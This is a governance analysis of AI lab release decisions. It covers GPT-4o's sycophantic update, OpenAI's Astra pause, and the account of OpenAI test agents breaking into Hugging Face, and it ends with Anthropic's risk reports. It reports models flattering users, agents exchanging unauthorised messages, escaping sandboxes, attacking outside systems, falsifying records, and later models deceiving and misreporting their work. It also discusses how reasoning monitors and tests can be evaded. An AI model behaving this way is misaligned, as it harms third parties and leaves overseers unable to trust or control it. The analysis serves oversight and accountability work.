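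A missing document is more informative when an investigator has asked for it and the organisation has good reason to produce it. The expert panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its protections for employees who act for the FAA were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. This conclusion is reasonable because favourable figures would have helped Boeing, and the panel had already agreed to keep them confidential.

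Records that mention safety have become harder to interpret since the Blue Bell decision. Jones Day advised directors to make sure their "efforts and records reflect this clear priority", but a board can change its records much more easily than its efforts. A standing agenda item called "safety" is now weak evidence of oversight unless the minutes also show a director asking for something and a manager later providing it.

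## Release reviews at AI labs and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders almost never see the minutes of an AI developer's release meetings, but they can read the company's published rules for release decisions and, occasionally, its account of a decision that went wrong. OpenAI published an unusually frank account after an April 2025 update made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users.

### Who decides on a release

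METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a safety framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These three divide responsibility for release decisions differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computers. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, or ask for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leaders then accept or reject its advice. A board committee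 oversees them, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under European law.

Anthropic gives its safety officer more formal power. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The governance rules do not cover disagreements between them.

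The two officers send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust normally just receive the decision, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. The feedback lets trustees see which objections the officers had received. But Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so a particular release may not have its own report.

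Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main document is the safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The February 2025 version gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It is less clear who could overrule these bodies. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

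Apart from some directors and trustees, all these reviewers work for the company whose model they review. The Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line of defence, so its approval is not assurance. The group also depends on the staff who test the models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

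### The GPT-4 test in India

A review body cannot act on a release it hasn't been told about. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once shared a Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to approve new models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that, according to colleagues, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first said the tests had not used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there without approval. OpenAI responded to the newspaper by defending its safety record in general terms.

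Microsoft's first answer may have been an honest mistake. An investigator could have settled the question by comparing the dates when users in each country first got a model with the dates when the board approved it. The board's files would not have been enough, because if nobody requested approval, there would be no paperwork, as with Boeing's missing removal record.

### How training produced the flattery

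GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The one in April 2025 made it sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

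OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

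An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on clicks. One change to training shifts 10 per cent of the total weight from the main signal to clicks, and another shifts 20 per cent.

| Training | Weight on main signal and clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
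|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% and 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| With the smaller change | 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| With the larger change | 70% and 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| With both | 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Anyone who tested each change separately would find that honest answers still scored higher. The real system has more signals than this, and OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

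### The evidence at launch

OpenAI reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than it reviewed severe risks such as bioweapons. It had four kinds of evidence about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

| Evidence | Result | What it was likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including on behaviour | Sycophancy, which none of the launch tests tracked |
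| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the launch | Harm to ordinary users, since the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious ones |
| A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their responses | Users seemed to like it | Any harm that appears after a user has clicked a button |
| Expert testers, who spend time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" | The cause, which none of them explicitly identified as sycophancy |

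Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become part of the launch review. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but apparently no risk owner had to check for it before each launch.

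OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts only in its longer account, on 2 May. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Someone who read only the April account would conclude that OpenAI had made a training mistake, and would not know that it had also made a questionable decision to release the update despite the testers' doubts.

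### Why the favourable numbers prevailed

OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective remarks, but went ahead because users in the trial had responded well. Escalation seems to have worked, since the concern reached people who could stop the launch. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, Rodney Rocha never sent his angriest e-mail. OpenAI was weak on challenge, because the objection had little chance of changing the decision when the figures were good.

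The user-trial figures deserved less trust than they got. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, and the trials counted those clicks too, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on these measures whether or not it gave better advice. The trials therefore partly remeasured what training had rewarded, though they looked like independent confirmation. The testers judged the model against the Model Spec and their own experience, so their unease deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

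Staff also had no way to measure what they felt about the new version. Columbia's engineers had a similar problem, because they needed photographs of the shuttle to prove that photographs were necessary. But a rough test of sycophancy would not have taken long to build. Staff could have written 200 prompts in which a user describes a false belief or a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

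There is a reasonable case for launching anyway. OpenAI can reverse an update to ChatGPT within days, and real use exposes problems that no test covers. People who know a model well may also dislike any change in its tone. I would find these reasons more persuasive if the stakes had been lower.

 
Many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice by then, and a rollback cannot undo advice that someone has already taken.

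### The withdrawal and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

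OpenAI then changed its review rules and now treats problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the review, give hands-on testing more weight and explain the known limitations of small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its launch.

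The blocking rule is the most important of these because it lowers the burden of proof on a tester. But OpenAI did not specify in the published version whose objection counts or how serious it must be, so the company could launch despite almost any objection and still claim to have followed the rule.

### What a decision log would have needed

OpenAI's two accounts explain the decision fairly well, but an outsider would need more detail to judge whether it was reasonable at the time.

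| Part of the log | What OpenAI has disclosed | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | "We decided" | A name or a role |
| Objection | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Each tester's own words, and how many testers had no concerns |
| User trial | Users seemed to like the model | The number of users, the length of the trial and the result on each measure |
| Standard | No launch test for sycophancy | The results that would have stopped the launch, set before the trial |
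| Options | Launch or withhold | Whether anyone suggested a short delay, or an update without the new click signal |
| Reply | The users' response was positive | Why this answered a concern about the model's behaviour |
| Reopen if | Staff monitored early use | Who could order a rollback, and on what evidence |

The date of the entry would matter as much as its contents. OpenAI wrote both accounts after it knew the outcome, so it could have remembered a passing remark as a warning or softened a blunt objection into "slightly off". An entry from 23 April, the day before the rollout, would help to rule out both.

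An outsider would also want the entries for earlier updates, to see how often testers had felt uneasy before a launch and how those launches went. Their unease was a poor warning if they had felt it before every launch and most launches went well, but the decision to override them looks much worse if they had felt it only this time.

### Holding back Astra in 2026

OpenAI made a more cautious choice in August 2026. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Separately, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI must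 have safeguards in place during development as well as before release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Staff used the time to isolate the training systems from the internet and extend their monitoring. If the new monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An investigator could check whether teams followed this escalation rule using the system's logs.

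On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. The large training run had restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time when running without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

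These posts contain more of what belongs in a decision log than the GPT-4o accounts do. They give a threshold OpenAI set in advance, test results, and the date and conditions of the restart. But neither post mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider cannot tell whether it recommended the pause or anyone objected to the restart.

The pause is better evidence of a risk culture than a written policy is because, by OpenAI's account, it was very expensive and delayed research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covered. The company also acted when it thought only that Astra might be Critical. However, the pause followed a serious public failure, much as Commonwealth Bank's board cut bonuses to zero only after a lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the new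 measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

In late September OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back.

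Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The 2025 rule may therefore have affected the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI has not made that connection in its accounts. But the decision was easier in one respect, because this time the test results were bad. Stopping a launch because experienced testers were uneasy about a model with good results would be stronger evidence that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o.

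OpenAI also reviews models earlier than it used to. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. This early check matters because a model capable of hacking can do damage before customers have access to it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the September decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Anthropic has a different worry, that if one careful developer voluntarily pauses while others continue, the least careful may set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay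 in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

Jackson's objection is stronger because a company has much more reason to announce that it held a model back than to disclose that it released one despite objections. OpenAI told the public about its testers' doubts over the GPT-4o update only after the launch had failed.

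## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in: early warnings that were not escalated

The break-in that preceded OpenAI's training pause happened during a test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran the test with agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task on their own. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. In late May, OpenAI's staff had already noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. Security staff came across the messages again on 27 June and let the test continue.

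OpenAI disclosed both warnings on 26 August, in a technical report and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents contain the dates of the warnings and the company's plans for handling future ones, but very little about the people who received the two warnings.

### From the first message to the disclosure

In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to break into particular pieces of software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the limit of what its models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages in a shared service meant to supply them with software. Three outside researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored (Wijk,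 Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message, asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
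| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
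| 19 July | An alert flags suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face soon anyway.

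### Who knew, and who could stop the tests

The rules in the table's last column are invented. Each is meant to bring together facts that different people at OpenAI already had. Alignment staff work on making models do what their developers intend.

| Date | Who knew | Known record | Who could stop the test | Rule that would have connected the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team that OpenAI has not named | None | Unclear | Anyone who sees an agent reach the internet from a closed environment tells security and alignment staff that day, and the run pauses until both reply |
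| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | An automated alert and the responders' findings | Unclear; on-call staff gave advice | Before advising on a stop, on-call staff look up earlier reports about the same service |
| 5 July | Leaders of incident response, who did not know about the message board | A security incident | Responders, who took the service offline | The incident file includes every alert and staff report about the service from the past 60 days |
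| 7 July | Unclear | None | Whoever approved the restart | Tests restart only after an alignment researcher has explained in writing why the agents attacked the service |

Late May was the best time to act, because OpenAI was still training the models involved. During the weeks when agents had both the message board and a way onto the internet, OpenAI trained the model that later led the attack. OpenAI's later analysis found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one of that model's training runs. The team had therefore noticed an early sign of a habit that training was probably strengthening. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, if anyone.

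On 27 June the responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought that a hacking test would inevitably set off hacking alerts, and that the agents were still inside OpenAI's network. That would have been a reasonable first guess, but much harder to defend if they knew that agents had reached the internet in May.

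The responders to the 4 July outage had the authority to act. When they found signs that someone had taken over the shared service, they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On-call staff had known about the message board for eight days, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know that it existed or what the communication between agents signified. This gap is the hardest to explain, because the information only had to get from the people who handled one security alert to the people in charge of the next.

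Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage, so investigators could reconstruct the messages later. But nobody who looked at the running service on 7 July would have seen them. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for photographs and managers refused. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any similar refusal of an employee's request to stop the tests. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without their messages from the time, outsiders can't tell whether someone dismissed a concern or nobody raised one.

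### A security fault or a misbehaving model

OpenAI later acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". If staff saw the outage in early July the same way, that would explain how competent people could handle it well and still miss its importance.

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was good by the standards of a security responder, who wants to know how an intruder got in, what they reached and how to close the route. OpenAI contained the damage, blocked the flaw and told the software's supplier about it. An alignment researcher would have asked why the agents had attacked the service, and whether they would look for another route once the first was closed.

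OpenAI strengthened its security and then gave its agents the same kind of impossible task. Stronger security is a sensible response to an outside intruder, but an agent that breaks in because it can't otherwise finish its assigned task may well look for another way in if the task doesn't change. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July attack, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved.

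The two kinds of staff would also rank the same event differently. Security teams usually judge severity by damage, such as stolen data or systems that stop working. An agent that gets around a restriction to fetch a missing file has done almost no damage, so the event looks minor to them. But it is serious as evidence of what the model will do when a task is hard and a restriction is in the way, especially if the company plans to give the model harder tasks. The security team can also correctly close its ticket once the repair works, and then nobody has a reason to ask the people who train the model to change anything.

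OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have prompted those questions. They check the reasoning its models write out as they work for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the break-in. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

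That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Even if it is right, one day is much less warning than the two weeks staff had after the alert of 27 June. Faster alerts are also of limited use if staff then let the test continue, as the on-call staff decided to do in June.

### OpenAI's new incident response

OpenAI plans to bring security, safety and alignment concerns into one process. It is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, how reports from monitors and employees reach the right people, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the planned triggers for escalation. Under that rule, on-call staff would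 have had to escalate the message board on 27 June, whether or not they thought it had done any harm.

These are the right gaps to close, but much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it. Under the heading "Changes made", the company wrote that it "is developing" the triggers and "will identify" the teams more specifically. It was also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm was already in use.

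California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes a possible early test of the new arrangements. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the allegation is accurate, detection had improved far more than the ability to stop a run. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

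On 16 September OpenAI also introduced a procedure for publicly reporting model misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing slightly more investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline, and the break-in would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Senior safety and alignment leaders decide which reports to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

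OpenAI published six cases along with the procedure. It had discovered at least two of them on 25 May, 16 weeks before publication, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts &amp; deception*. In one, an unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in an answer. OpenAI found this at about the time the internal team noticed agents on the message board. The same people may have seen both. If not, two groups had evidence in the same week that models were using the internet without permission, and a shared incident log would have shown both observations together.

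The technical report mainly covered technical lessons. OpenAI was "separately continuing to review" how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and it linked that review to the early signals that could have brought a quicker response. This review is the most relevant work here, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its results by early December. It could establish what the team did with its observation in May and why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test in June.

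### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

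The researchers worked under fairly restrictive terms. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test, and OpenAI set the dates they would cover. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

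| | Within the investigation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards | The first messages and the internal team's observation in May; the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July |
| Subject | What the agents did, their reasoning, how they worked together and whether they hid anything | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated and what it planned to fix |
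| Documents | Agents' transcripts and messages | OpenAI's technical report, which the researchers did not see before publication |

OpenAI chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day. That date is sensible for studying the attack, but it excludes the earliest warning. The on-call staff's decision of 27 June fell within the dates, but none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff did.

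OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend only two days on site, but it invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. It eventually gave them transcripts from the agents behind more than 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all in small tests, so investigators should check machine-written records against an independent source.

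The investigation provides good evidence about how the agents behaved but almost none about how OpenAI handled the warnings. METR wants more access in future, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports its proposal that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. An inquiry into escalation would also need on-call notes, staff messages and interviews with the decision-makers, much like the evidence the NTSB collected from Boeing's factory.

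### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models and created a public nuisance, which under California law is something that harms a community or a large number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

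The state wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants. Even if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the ordered changes and the loss of profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. After July, OpenAI used improved monitors to search millions of past runs, so the count partly reflects how thoroughly it searched, just as a hospital's incident count depends on how freely its staff report. The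 gap between 80 and 27 raises the separate question of what OpenAI did with cases it had already found, though some may have been minor or still under investigation.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point has support, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But other labs' incidents don't disprove the allegation that OpenAI missed its own warnings.

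The state's claims were untested in court when it filed them. The published facts support the allegation of missed warnings fairly well, since OpenAI has admitted weaknesses in how it escalated them, but they are weaker evidence that growth was the reason. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after opening a security incident. It may have done so under pressure to move fast, or because it sincerely believed the repair had worked. Staff messages about the restart would help settle this, and the lawsuit may be outsiders' best chance of getting them. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

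### A learning culture, or disclosure after exposure

The technical report is some evidence that OpenAI learns from its mistakes, because it includes damaging facts that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Hugging Face could find out that it had been attacked, but not that OpenAI's on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI (2026) also promised more details in its first announcement, on 21 July, before most of the outside pressure had built up. The technical report said that early signals "could have" triggered a quicker response, and the summary of 26 August went a little further by saying that they "should have".

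The timing supports a less generous reading, that OpenAI disclosed the incident because it had little choice. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI contacted it about OpenAI's role, as KQED reported, and had already announced it. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not mention the warnings of May and June, although its investigators may not yet have pieced them together. Within days, AI executives were publicly demanding more information, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). If OpenAI expected to have to hand over its records, it had a good reason to publish the worst of them first, in its own words.

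Public exposure explains when OpenAI spoke, and perhaps why, but not fully how much it admitted. The stronger objection to calling this a learning culture is that OpenAI did most of its learning after the harm. It could have learned from near misses in May, in June and on 5 July, but each time it either carried on or repaired only the immediate fault. The six cases it published in September are slightly better evidence of a learning culture, because outside victims had not already announced all six. But OpenAI had known about some of them since May, and it published them while critics were asking why it disclosed such incidents so late.

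Publishing the separate review, with what staff wrote at the time, would make the generous reading easier to believe. So would a record of responders stopping a test over a signal that turned out to be harmless. Monitors and people both make mistakes, so if OpenAI's staff never stop a test unnecessarily, they are probably letting some dangerous ones continue.

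## Anthropic's risk reports and the outsiders who check them

OpenAI brought in outside researchers after its agents had attacked another company. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that supplied two of those researchers, review its risk assessments. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but twice in 2026 it found that Anthropic's evidence was not good enough to show this.

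### What a risk report claims

In a risk report, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains its reasoning. In the first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from models acting on their own to be very low but not fully negligible. The report lists its four authors and the two colleagues who reviewed it, so outsiders know whom to ask.

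The second full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's experts write these reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them, as well as releases. Claude, Anthropic's model, also reviewed the August assessment of misalignment. A model may well spot a mistake in an argument about itself, but its review cannot count as assurance.

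Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The most important ones concern a model that is severely misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing. Anthropic argues that this is very unlikely, and that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

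Anthropic concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. It thinks that experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make hidden misalignment "unlikely", and that two arguments about how training shapes a model make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons, but they add much less if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic mentions among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could pass the current tests, and earlier models could have passed theirs the same way.

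*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, describes what had changed since February. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously undetected eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Ratings that change with the evidence are a good sign in any risk register, though eleven months is a long time for a gap in a safeguard to go unnoticed.

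Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through several other lapses that Anthropic listed. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the training process graded the reasoning that models write out as they work. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that graders like, which makes the monitors that read it less useful. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either lapse, so these admissions are better evidence of candour than the favourable conclusions in Anthropic's report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

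Staff can also report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version promised them protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer's conduct could go to the board, which matters because the officer helps approve the decisions staff are most likely to complain about. As with Boeing's Speak Up channel, offering a way to report is weak evidence that staff trust it. The number of reports, and what Anthropic did about each one, would be more informative.

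### The policy revision of February 2026

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to slowing down or stopping, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its place, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thinks every developer should have to take.

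Anthropic made the change mainly because it worried about pausing alone while less careful developers continued. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

Critics objected to the broken promise and to the policy that replaced it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Anthropic can rewrite the new policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Mowshowitz calls the document a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz cites, argues that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company, while it is ahead, does less than it asks of the whole industry.

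Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's reply to a similar list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei's best example is the Mythos class of models. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but gave only selected partners access until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. If so, Anthropic gave up part of its lead out of caution in the same months that it withdrew its promise to be cautious. A decision log could confirm this account if it recorded who argued for an earlier release and what Anthropic expected to lose by the delay.

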